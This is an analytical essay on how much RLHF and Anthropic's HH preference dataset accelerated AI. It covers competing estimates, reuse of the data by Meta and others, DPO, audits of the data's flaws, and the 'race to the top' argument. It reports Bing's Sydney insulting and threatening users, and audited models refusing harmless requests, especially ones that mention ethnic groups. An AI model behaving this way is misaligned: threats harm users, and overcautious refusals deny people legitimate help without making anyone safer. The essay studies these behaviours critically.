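Responsiveness here is the percentage by which progress speeds up when investment rises by 1%. It would be 1 if doubling investment doubled the speed of progress, but it is probably lower because talented researchers are scarce and the best ideas get funded first. The table applies the model to one year of extra investment. Its last two rows include a multiplier that Habryka proposed.

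| Extra investment | Effective share | Weeks gained if responsiveness is 0.4 | Weeks gained if responsiveness is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion out of $500 billion | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| $10 billion out of $200 billion | 5% | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| The same $10 billion out of $500 billion, counted three times | 6% | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| The same $10 billion out of $200 billion, counted five times | 25% | 5.2 | 13.0 |

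A responsiveness of about 0.4 roughly reproduces Christiano's estimate for a single year. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would do three to five times as much to bring AGI closer as average AI spending, because more of it would go to companies trying to build AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. The rest came from the possibility that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and from an expectation that early investment would draw in more. At a responsiveness of 0.4, even in the most generous row of the table, the extra money would have to last between one and a half and three years to produce a speed-up of 8 to 16 weeks.

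These figures are guesses multiplied by other guesses, and Habryka said he was very uncertain about the multiplier. The total is also doubtful. One commenter calculated that a large technology company investing $50 billion would have to hire about 55,000 people, assuming $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment for each. The commenter thought $50 billion was more realistic for all the major companies together. Adding the $100 billion that Habryka assigned to newer companies would give a total of $150 billion, of which ChatGPT's $10 billion would be about 7%.

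Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano later estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent, or "a few days". The percentage is consistent with the number of days, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He guessed that this put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten.

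### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Christiano's case depends on RLHF being only slightly better than supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. He pointed to two models OpenAI sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF, and it was modestly better in the side-by-side comparisons he had seen.

Users in the discussion reported mixed experiences. One who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and a less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation but soon noticed that ChatGPT was much better. A third thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying.

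OpenAI's documentation shows that these comparisons are less conclusive than they seem. Both text-davinci models came from the GPT-3.5 series, which was stronger than the original GPT-3. The big improvement that regular users noticed therefore came from both a better base model and training to follow instructions. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, since it generally used the best data it had at the time.

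More importantly, text-davinci-002 had also learned from human judgments, because OpenAI trained it to imitate model-written responses that people had rated highly. Comparing it with text-davinci-003 shows how much the preference model and reinforcement learning added to a simpler use of human ratings, but not how an assistant would have done without any ratings. Christiano's claim that RLHF in the narrow sense was replaceable could be right even if ChatGPT depended heavily on people's preferences.

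ChatGPT had both kinds of training. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, people first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate those conversations. OpenAI then trained it with RLHF. A direct test of RLHF's effect would compare ChatGPT with a version that stopped after the first stage, but OpenAI never released one.

### Bing's Sydney

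In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to its Bing search engine. It insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka saw the chatbot as a natural experiment. If Branwen was right, Habryka argued, the next-best method to RLHF had produced an "economically unviable" product, so RLHF had mattered a lot.

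Others blamed Microsoft's execution. One commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users deliberately published pages for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor training data might be the cause but doubted it. He offered to bet that more supervised training would still leave worse failures than ChatGPT's.

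In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4. Sydney's base model was therefore probably stronger than ChatGPT's. This makes the two harder to compare, but it also means that a weak base model doesn't explain Sydney's behaviour. Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of conversations, the kind of crude fix Christiano expected companies to find. The product stayed online, so "unviable" was too strong. But if Branwen's guess about the training was right, Sydney is still decent evidence that a large company could get into serious trouble without good preference training.

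One commenter tried to reconcile the two cases by suggesting that supervised training and RLHF might produce similarly good answers, but that RLHF might be much better at preventing terrible ones. Typical comparisons between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would hardly detect this difference, because few involve users trying to provoke the model. But a company deciding whether to launch a product may care most about the product's worst answers.

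In helpful and harmless (HH) training, the helpfulness data has the more obvious link to scores on capability benchmarks. But the harmlessness data may have sped up the field at least as much, by making large companies willing to release chatbots to the public.

### Who would have done it otherwise?

Christiano thought that without him, John Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Schulman was a specialist in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and his team built ChatGPT.

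Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if colleagues had argued that it would speed up commercialisation. Better evidence would be an RLHF team at a company with no connection to Christiano. Habryka excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind published an RLHF-trained assistant called Sparrow in September 2022, but it isn't an independent case either, because one of the project's leaders, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on preference training for language models.

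The long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT also supports Habryka's argument. It lasted nearly two and a half years, though he remembered it as a year and a half. If RLHF had been an obvious way to make money, a purely commercial laboratory might have tried it in that time. Christiano replies that the earlier models were too weak for RLHF to matter much commercially, and that companies would have turned to it once it did.

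A reader objected that, by this defence, developing RLHF for the sake of safety achieved nothing, because others would have developed it anyway. Christiano answered that most research has its effect by getting something done sooner and in a different way. His position is consistent if the safety benefits arrived before the commercial ones. Researchers could begin studying the method's failures in 2017, while products hardly used it before 2022, so an early start could have given safety research several extra years and brought the boom forward by much less.

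The same group also carried the method into products, which weakens this argument. By Christiano's account, his team refined its results until they seemed ready for production, and some members then began applying them in an effort that became a separate team. A group that wanted only the safety benefits could have stopped earlier. Christiano thinks safety-minded researchers are more open to criticism for helping to train language models in the first place than for their work on RLHF.

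### Would a delay have lasted?

Even if avoiding RLHF had delayed the boom, Christiano expected most of the benefit to disappear later. People would have kept underestimating AI while the underlying models improved. When they discovered what the models could do, investment would have risen faster and from a lower level. He called the gap between what is possible and what people are using an "overhang".

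Suppose that without RLHF the boom had started 12 weeks later, but faster investment then made up nine of those weeks. Advanced AI would arrive only three weeks later, and the last stage before it would be nine weeks shorter. Christiano thinks that is a bad trade because he expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous. For the same reason, he would rather the first transformative AI systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. At the lower price, companies would have more room to scale up suddenly.

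ChatGPT's reception shows that this kind of gap can exist. Developers had had access to much of its underlying ability for months before public interest arrived all at once. But this doesn't show how much of a delay companies could later make up. The commenter's calculation about hiring 55,000 people suggests a limit, because even a very rich company can't quickly turn money into staff and data centres. Extra investment in 2023 also paid for chip production that would not otherwise have existed, so a later boom would have started with less hardware.

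Another reader asked why people shouldn't decide not to hurry when the delay ended. The reader also doubted that more advanced AI would be a better setting for safety work, since it would help reckless developers too. The overhang argument assumes that nobody could coordinate a slowdown later. A researcher choosing a project in 2017 could reasonably assume this, but governments and companies can make such coordination possible.

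The same problem has come up in recent proposals to slow AI down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Anthropic replied that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods and would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Limiting one source of progress may therefore let progress from another build up.

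Christiano also objected to slowing AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this strategy to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. That opposition might help someone who only wanted lower taxes, but existing taxes would do more damage.

### Nielsen's objection

The scientist Michael Nielsen thought Christiano was "only partially facing up" to the effects of his work. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He argues that if ChatGPT had turned out like Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users quickly got to post offensive messages, newspapers would still be giving AI only "minor mentions on page 19". He adds that nobody would build nuclear bombs if they went off at random, so the systems that control when they explode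 are part of what makes the nuclear threat possible.

Nielsen and Christiano are largely answering different questions. Nielsen imagines a world with no working methods for controlling chatbots, whereas Christiano imagines one in which companies use the next-best method. Alignment work as a whole could have been essential to the boom even if each researcher's part in it was small and replaceable. Christiano's comparison is the relevant one for a researcher choosing a project, but it would do little to reassure someone deciding whether the whole field should do such work.

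The Tay comparison is also extreme. Text-davinci-002 and LaMDA suggest that a company could have made a reasonably coherent assistant without RLHF, and Sydney got far more attention than page 19 despite its behaviour. Nielsen's claim is more plausible for adoption by businesses and governments, which have more to lose from an unpredictable system than curious members of the public.

Nielsen says he is torn, because practical work may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems but may also hasten the danger. He doesn't conclude that researchers should stop. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he puts more weight on the downsides. He argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, including the ability to develop catastrophic weapons, and that alignment does little about this because others can build or modify systems without the safeguards. Someone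 who accepts that argument would tolerate much less acceleration in exchange for better-behaved assistants, even if Christiano is right about the number of weeks.

### What has driven progress since ChatGPT

AI progress sped up after ChatGPT, though not immediately. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and likewise attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

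Money that ChatGPT attracted in early 2023 could well have contributed to faster progress in 2024, because new data centres take a year or more to build. Reasoning models might also have arrived later without that money, so the dates alone can't show how much of the progress came from the new method and how much came from the investment that paid for it.

Recent figures make it easier to see the direct contribution of preference training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss but different capability scores, the difference in scores must come from something other than better text prediction. The table gives some of Kaplan's figures, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal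 version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. Lorica attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had a better base model but did not reason at length, scored only 10 points more than GPT-4o. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

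Little of that 22-point gain can be due to preference training, because GPT-4o was already a preference-trained assistant. The main additions in o1 and o3 were more computation when answering and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The preference model plays no part in rewards based on those checks.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that, except for GPT-4.5, its progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in reasoning and other "post-training" (everything developers do to a model after pretraining). The figures have some weaknesses, because OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide up text.

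For models with public parameters, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the progress came from outside pretraining. The study fitted this equation to 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026:

capability score = a + b × pretraining loss + c × release date

The yearly improvement among models with equally good base models, c, was 6.9 points. That is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily carries over to closed models such as Claude and GPT.

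That 52% covers every improvement after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and longer reasoning, so it isn't preference training's share alone. If preference training had given each of the 19 models the same boost, it would increase a and leave c unchanged. Only improvements in preference training during those 18 months could contribute to the 52%, and the study doesn't separate them from the other improvements.

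Since early 2026, pretraining has become more important again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as between 2022 and 2025. Pachocki argues that other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. His view is compatible with Kaplan's figures if reinforcement learning draws out ability that the base model would otherwise rarely use. If he is right, preference training explains even less of the recent progress.

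Preference training could still have contributed indirectly. The researchers who applied it to language models had to build software for reinforcement learning on them, and others could later replace the preference model with a program that checks answers. But the later method works without preference training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. By then reinforcement learning on language models was no longer a new idea, so the example doesn't show how much longer R1-Zero would have taken without the work on RLHF.

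## Who used the published methods and preference data?

Meta, Tencent and many smaller groups trained models on the HH dataset, and most of the well-documented users used both its helpfulness and harmlessness data. The harmlessness data has worse flaws, but it was probably the more valuable contribution because public data on harmlessness was scarce, while other public data on helpfulness existed.

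### What Anthropic released

Anthropic published nearly everything another laboratory would need to repeat its 2022 work, except the models. Bai and colleagues gave their settings for reinforcement learning, including how many times to reuse each response (up to four, for stability) and when to halve the learning rate (every 100,000 samples). They considered their procedure simpler than OpenAI's. They also described retraining the preference model and the assistant about once a week on new comparisons, and crowdworkers judged the assistant significantly better as a result.

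For the helpfulness data, they fitted a formula for how often a preference model agrees with the crowdworkers:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the preference model and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point and doubling the model's size adds about half a point. The team wanted to know whether to spend money on more data or larger models, and a competitor could use the formula to answer the same question.

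Anthropic also contributed Askell and colleagues' 2021 comparisons to BIG-Bench, a public collection of 204 tasks for language models. The best preference model chose the better response in 86% of these comparisons, while people averaged 75%.

The helpfulness data came out with the paper in April 2022, and the harmlessness data followed later. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the complete dataset, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. Nearly three quarters are about helpfulness. The dataset has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

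### Why Anthropic shared the data

Bai and colleagues gave their reasons for sharing data under the heading "Alignment Data as a Public Good". They thought that dealing convincingly with failures of advanced AI would require a community of researchers who could test systems themselves, which would be almost impossible if each organisation kept its knowledge of alignment private. Sharing data seemed to them the easiest way to let others check results, and they regretted that alignment researchers did not usually do it.

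They also thought that private companies shouldn't alone decide how AI models behave. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a high-quality preference dataset and involve a wider range of people in the decisions. Developers could then use the dataset for training and testing.

The team expected companies to resist sharing their data by citing user privacy, so it recommended keeping alignment data separate from commercial data. It warned that AI might become less safe overall if companies guarded alignment as a commercial advantage. Keeping the data separate has become harder now that companies train models on their customers' reactions, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o on ChatGPT users' ratings.

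Bai and colleagues accepted that people could use language models for harm, but wrote that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". That is too strong. In the next section of the paper, they themselves worry that others could use preference training for censorship, fraud and misinformation, or combine it with commercial goals such as persuasion and user engagement. The harmlessness data also identifies the more harmful response in every pair, so anyone could easily reverse the reward, though someone with bad intentions would probably find it easier to use a helpful-only model.

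### Which half did other developers take?

Meta's use of the data is the best documented among large companies. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on a family of assistants with public parameters, lists 122,387 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 of its harmlessness comparisons, which is nearly the whole dataset. Together they make up 5.7% of the 2.9 million comparisons listed. Meta collected about half of the total itself, and most of the rest came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

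The 5.7% probably understates how useful the data was at the start. Meta used public datasets to get its preference models working while it was still collecting its own comparisons. It kept them afterwards because they did no apparent harm and might make it harder for the assistant to exploit errors in the preference models' scores.

Meta also adopted the distinction between helpfulness and harmlessness. It trained a separate preference model for each because Bai and colleagues had found that the two goals can conflict. Meta trained the safety model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and all of its own safety comparisons, plus a small share of helpfulness data. During reinforcement learning, the safety model provided the reward if the request was potentially unsafe or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness model provided it otherwise.

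The harmlessness comparisons were the only public safety data on Meta's list. The helpfulness comparisons were easier to replace because they made up only about 8% of the public data on answer quality. Their one advantage was that they came from conversations with an assistant, while much of the other data consisted of summaries and forum posts.

Smaller projects used the dataset too. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) describes the training data of several public preference models. OpenAssistant, an early volunteer project to build an open chatbot, trained its preference model on the HH dataset and three others. The developers of SteamSHP-XL used only the helpfulness half and combined it with votes from Reddit. Meta tested both models alongside its own, and the results show how leaving out the harmlessness half can affect a preference model.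 The table gives the share of Anthropic's comparisons on which each model agreed with the crowdworkers.

| Preference model | Anthropic data in its training | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | Helpfulness half only | 66.8% | 34.2% |
| OpenAssistant | Both halves | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| Llama 2, helpfulness model | Sample of the public data | 72.0% | 71.0% |
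| Llama 2, safety model | All harmlessness data, some helpfulness data | 55.4% | 74.7% |

SteamSHP-XL gave the higher score to the more harmful response about two thirds of the time. An assistant trained to maximize that score would probably learn to comply with harmful requests.

Chinese companies also borrowed from Anthropic. For *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) at Tencent trained an English preference model on both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's data, without distinguishing between them. They also collected Chinese comparisons, in quantities similar to Meta's, and had annotators judge them by Bai and colleagues' criteria of helpfulness and harmlessness.

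Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes using Anthropic's method of first training the preference model on a large collection of general comparisons. Alibaba tested the resulting model on Anthropic's helpfulness data but reported no test on the harmlessness data. It also called its own two datasets "Helpful-base" and "Helpful-online", the names Anthropic had used for parts of the HH dataset. The tests suggest that helpfulness was Alibaba's main interest at this stage, but they don't show whether it trained on Anthropic's data.

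A few researchers used only the harmlessness half of the preference data. For example, *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used it to study training methods that require fewer computing resources.

These examples aren't a representative sample, but they help to show how much the choice matters. In the invented example from the discussion of baselines, a helpful-only model ended up 13 points less safe than its capability would predict, and a model trained on both kinds of data ended up 17.5 points safer. If p is the share of developers who use both halves and the rest use only helpfulness data, the average effect is

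17.5p − 13(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above about 43%. The real threshold could be very different, and a developer with millions of users matters more than a university experiment. Still, the documented uses don't suggest that most developers discarded the harmlessness half.

Developers have used the general method more widely than the data, often leaving out the harmlessness training. According to *TuCo* (2025), the developers of Mistral and Vicuna trained those assistants only to follow instructions. Zephyr-Gemma's developers used preference training, but with synthetic data that focused on helpfulness rather than harmlessness.

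### A simpler way to train on preferences

The HH dataset also helped to establish an algorithm that made preference training cheaper. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs neither a separate preference model nor reinforcement learning. It adjusts the assistant directly to minimise

loss = −log σ(β × (change for chosen response − change for rejected response))

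Each change is the logarithm of the response's current probability minus the logarithm of its probability at the start of training. The constant β was usually 0.1. If training has made the chosen response 20 times as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, the changes are about +3 and −3, so the loss is −log σ(0.6) ≈ 0.44, down from 0.69 at the start.

The researchers tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and the HH dataset. On HH, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model and used GPT-4 to compare its responses with the ones crowdworkers had preferred. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat the crowdworkers' choices. It did about as well as generating 128 responses and picking the one that a preference model scored highest.

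The training data included both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves, but the researchers asked GPT-4 only which response was "more helpful". GPT-4 sometimes took harm into account anyway. In one case, it favoured a refusal to look for a man's home address over the dataset's preferred response, which gave some background about him. But a method that made the assistant slightly more helpful and much less safe could still have done well in this comparison.

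According to its developers, DPO "meaningfully reduces the barrier" to training models on human preferences. That makes it easier for anyone to build an assistant, whether or not they care about safety. Only part of the credit for DPO belongs to the HH dataset, because the researchers also had public comparisons of summaries to test it on.

### Flaws in the harmlessness half

The crowdworkers had to choose even when both responses were bad. To find out what they had accepted as the better response, Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred responses in the harmlessness half and sorted them into three groups:

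- **Acceptable (11.8%):** the assistant refused for safety reasons, or explained the problem and gave advice.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%):** the assistant wrote nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it.
- **Harmful (43.7%):** the assistant helped with the request or expressed a harmful opinion, but the other response was worse.

These judgments are partly subjective. When the team annotated 400 conversations a second time, agreement on individual cases was only moderate, though the overall proportions hardly changed.

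The training method affects how much the harmful responses matter. When both responses in a pair are bad, a preference model can still learn something useful from the difference between them, but a model trained to imitate the preferred response learns to give a bad response. The auditors, the DPO researchers, and Kim and Seo all began by training models to imitate preferred responses from the dataset, while Bai and colleagues skipped that step.

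The auditors also used DPO to train three older models, chosen because they had not already had extensive safety training. They then tested the trained models on XSTest.

| Base model | Training data | Refused unsafe requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Both halves | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
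| Pythia 2.8B | Both halves | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | Both halves | 62.5% | 26.0% |

The harmlessness data clearly increased refusals, but some of the responses counted as refusals probably showed confusion instead. The team counted any response that contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and many responses apologised for not understanding. For example, when someone asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on both halves responded that it didn't understand the question. It had probably learned this from the many unhelpful responses that crowdworkers had preferred to harmful ones.

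The errors also affected some groups more than others. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half, while "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness half. The auditors wrote harmless requests that differed only in the group they mentioned. GPT-2 large, trained on both halves, refused 92% of those about African Americans and 30% of those about young people. Removing every training example whose prompt mentioned one of 50 groups reduced refusals for nearly all of those groups, so the imbalance in the data was probably part of the cause.

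The helpfulness half has errors too. The DPO paper includes a conversation in which a user asks for 7 plus 2 and the crowdworker's preferred response is 11.

### Current use and replacements

By 2024, researchers had cited Bai and colleagues' work more than 1,000 times and used the dataset to train more than 200 models, according to the audit. Chehbouni and colleagues examined 100 of the most relevant citing papers and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to compare methods of preference training or cited the work as background. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) covers four public preference datasets that researchers frequently use, including this one.

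Researchers were still using the preference data in 2026. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained and tested models on both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves and described the dataset as "a standard benchmark for alignment research". After removing long examples, the study had 35,908 harmlessness and 34,873 helpfulness comparisons for training, a much more even balance than in the full dataset. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) used the data with Qwen3-8B-Base, a much newer model, and scored responses for humour as well as helpfulness and harmlessness.

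The data probably adds little to the capabilities of models like these, because its responses came from models built in 2022. Researchers now use it mainly as a shared benchmark for comparing algorithms. A better algorithm could still help a company that trains on private data, so some of the capabilities externality remains.

AI-generated comparisons have replaced much of the human data. UltraFeedback contains 64,000 examples of feedback written by GPT-4, and its creators used it to train the preference model UltraRM before adding human comparisons, including some of Anthropic's. Another preference model, StarlingRM-34B, was trained on Nectar, which is also AI-generated. Kim and Seo used StarlingRM-34B as their standard of quality because it led a public ranking of preference models.

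Some newer datasets still use human judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected them across a range of tasks and languages, then tested the resulting assistants on MT-Bench and two other measures of how well a model handles users' requests. These tests provide little evidence about safety, and MT-Bench scores correlate strongly with capability.

The BeaverTails dataset fixes the main flaw in Anthropic's harmlessness data. Its annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it raised no concern in any category. They then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response can rank as less harmful than the alternative and still be labeled unsafe.

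### Was it right to publish?

Outside researchers have used the data as Bai and colleagues hoped. Chehbouni and colleagues audited it and found flaws, and Tanwar and Atanasova used it to study how helpfulness and harmlessness compete inside a model. Neither group needed Anthropic's help or much computing power. Each training run in the audit took about four hours on four graphics processors, which a university can afford. If Anthropic had instead invited a few people to inspect the data privately, it would have had to guess who would find something.

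The publication also gave other developers a baseline to copy, and Meta adopted both the method and the concern for harmlessness. Chehbouni and colleagues think this influence was partly bad. Half of the papers in their survey mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable consequence of making models safer, although some of the conflict comes from poor data. Refusing a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group makes a model less helpful without making anyone safer.

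The main argument against publishing is that it helps competitors, including careless ones. The data did save Meta some early work, but it probably made little difference to large companies in the long run, since Meta went on to collect 1.4 million comparisons and Tencent collected its own. OpenAI had also published the InstructGPT method a month before Anthropic's paper.

The published method wasn't easy to apply, either. The DPO researchers tried a public model that others had trained on the HH dataset with full RLHF, but could not find a prompt or setting that made it outperform a base model less than half its size.

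Later work suggests that much of the helpfulness signal was easy to reproduce anyway. For open-ended questions, Kim and Seo replaced the preference model with a simple formula:

reward = (number of words / 100) × share of three-word sequences that are unique × relevance to the question

For questions with a definite answer, the researchers rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead. Assistants trained this way often did better than those trained with UltraRM. These assistants had first learned from the HH dataset's preferred responses, so the formula did not completely replace human data. But a competitor who understood the formula in 2022 could have managed with much less human data.

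Anthropic released all the helpfulness comparisons first. It could instead have published the harmlessness comparisons with only a small sample of the helpfulness ones, which would have shared the data that was hardest to find elsewhere and given competitors less help with building a product. Some helpfulness data would still have been necessary, because Meta found that a 10% share made its safety model more accurate when both responses were safe.

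The company explained its general policy in March 2023, in the same statement where it argued for safety research on frontier models. It said it generally did not publish capability research, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It put RLHF in a different category, "alignment capabilities", and acknowledged that such methods are often economically valuable. The policy therefore allowed it to publish work like the 2022 paper, even though that paper reported higher test scores and better coding.

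Anthropic has since shared some information about capabilities, such as the pretraining losses that Kaplan published in December 2026. This fits the earlier policy reasonably well, because a loss figure doesn't explain how to build a model. The 2022 paper contained much more practical knowledge. Under such a policy, classifying a method as alignment work can decide whether competitors can read about it, so a company needs to measure the method's effect on capability before it publishes.

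## Do commercially valuable safety methods start a race to the top?

Anthropic has argued since 2023 that safety methods with commercial value encourage other developers to take safety more seriously. Events since then support only part of the argument. Developers have readily copied safety practices that are easy to adopt or help sell a product. They have copied more demanding ones in weaker forms, if at all, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own most demanding promise.

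### The argument in steps

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives three reasons for counting RLHF as safety research even though it makes money. Later safety methods build on it, and it makes models more useful for alignment research. It may also influence other companies. If alignment research makes models more valuable, Anthropic reasoned, other developers may invest more in making their models safer and in detecting failures. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

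1. A developer finds a safety method that also improves its product.
2. Customers reward the developer for the better product.
3. Rivals notice and copy the method.
4. Once most developers use the method, people come to expect it, and a developer without it looks careless.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this kind of process a "race to the top". He has said in interviews that a company influences its rivals most when it shows that safety needn't make it less competitive. His fullest account, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also covers practices that don't improve the product. It describes "market-like forces" that reward responsible companies, with recruitment as the main example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done this,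 other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

A practice could plausibly spread this way, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

The 2023 statement explained less about how the influence would work. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the statement, Andy Matuschak objected that it never explained why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's published safety work. His objection concerns the weakest step in the argument, the claim that rivals will copy Anthropic.

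### When it pays to copy

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a safety method. The table gives their profits in invented units, with A's profit first. If only B adopts the method, the two figures in the middle row swap places.

| | Method that pays for itself | Costly method | Costly method, with outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
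| Only A adopts | 13, 7 | 6, 12 | 11, 7 |
| Both adopt | 11, 11 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |

If the method pays for itself, A should adopt it whatever B does. Adopting it earns A 13 instead of 10 if B doesn't adopt, and 11 instead of 7 if B does. The same is true for B, so neither company needs the other to set an example.

If the method is costly, A loses 4 by adopting it alone. B then has no reason to follow, because it earns 12 without the method and only 8 with it. A's adoption has also made going without the method more profitable for B than it was before.

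The last column adds pressure from the recruits, customers and journalists in Amodei's account. Their approval adds 5 to the earnings of a company that adopts the method alone, and their disapproval takes 5 from a company that lags behind. A now earns 11 by going first. B earns 8 by following and 7 by lagging, so it follows. This is a real race to the top, but it happens only if the pressure is worth more than the 4 that adoption costs. Both companies end up earning less than at the start, so both would be better off if the norm lapsed.

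A leader can still matter when a method is profitable to use, because inventing a method usually costs more than copying it. If developing the method cost 5 and using it gained A only 3, A would lose money by inventing it, but B could profitably copy the published version. A company that cares about safety for its own sake might therefore develop a method that purely commercial rivals would then copy. How much credit it deserves depends on how soon someone else would have developed the method, and Christiano and Habryka disagreed about this in the case of RLHF.

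The table also shows a gap in the 2023 argument. A rival that sees preference training sell products hasn't learned that customers will also pay for the detection of rare or hidden failures, which they may never notice.

### Refusals and published principles

Refusal training has spread widely, and Anthropic's research influenced how some companies do it. For example, it influenced Meta's use of a separate preference model for safety. But Meta would probably have trained its assistant to refuse harmful requests anyway. Microsoft's offensive chatbot Tay had already badly embarrassed the company, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which refused some inappropriate requests, before Anthropic sold a product.

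Refusals make an assistant slightly less helpful, but for a company with a famous consumer product, the commercial benefit probably outweighs that loss. This can be different for a smaller company that mainly serves developers. Mistral trained an early assistant only to follow instructions, although the method for training refusals was public by then.

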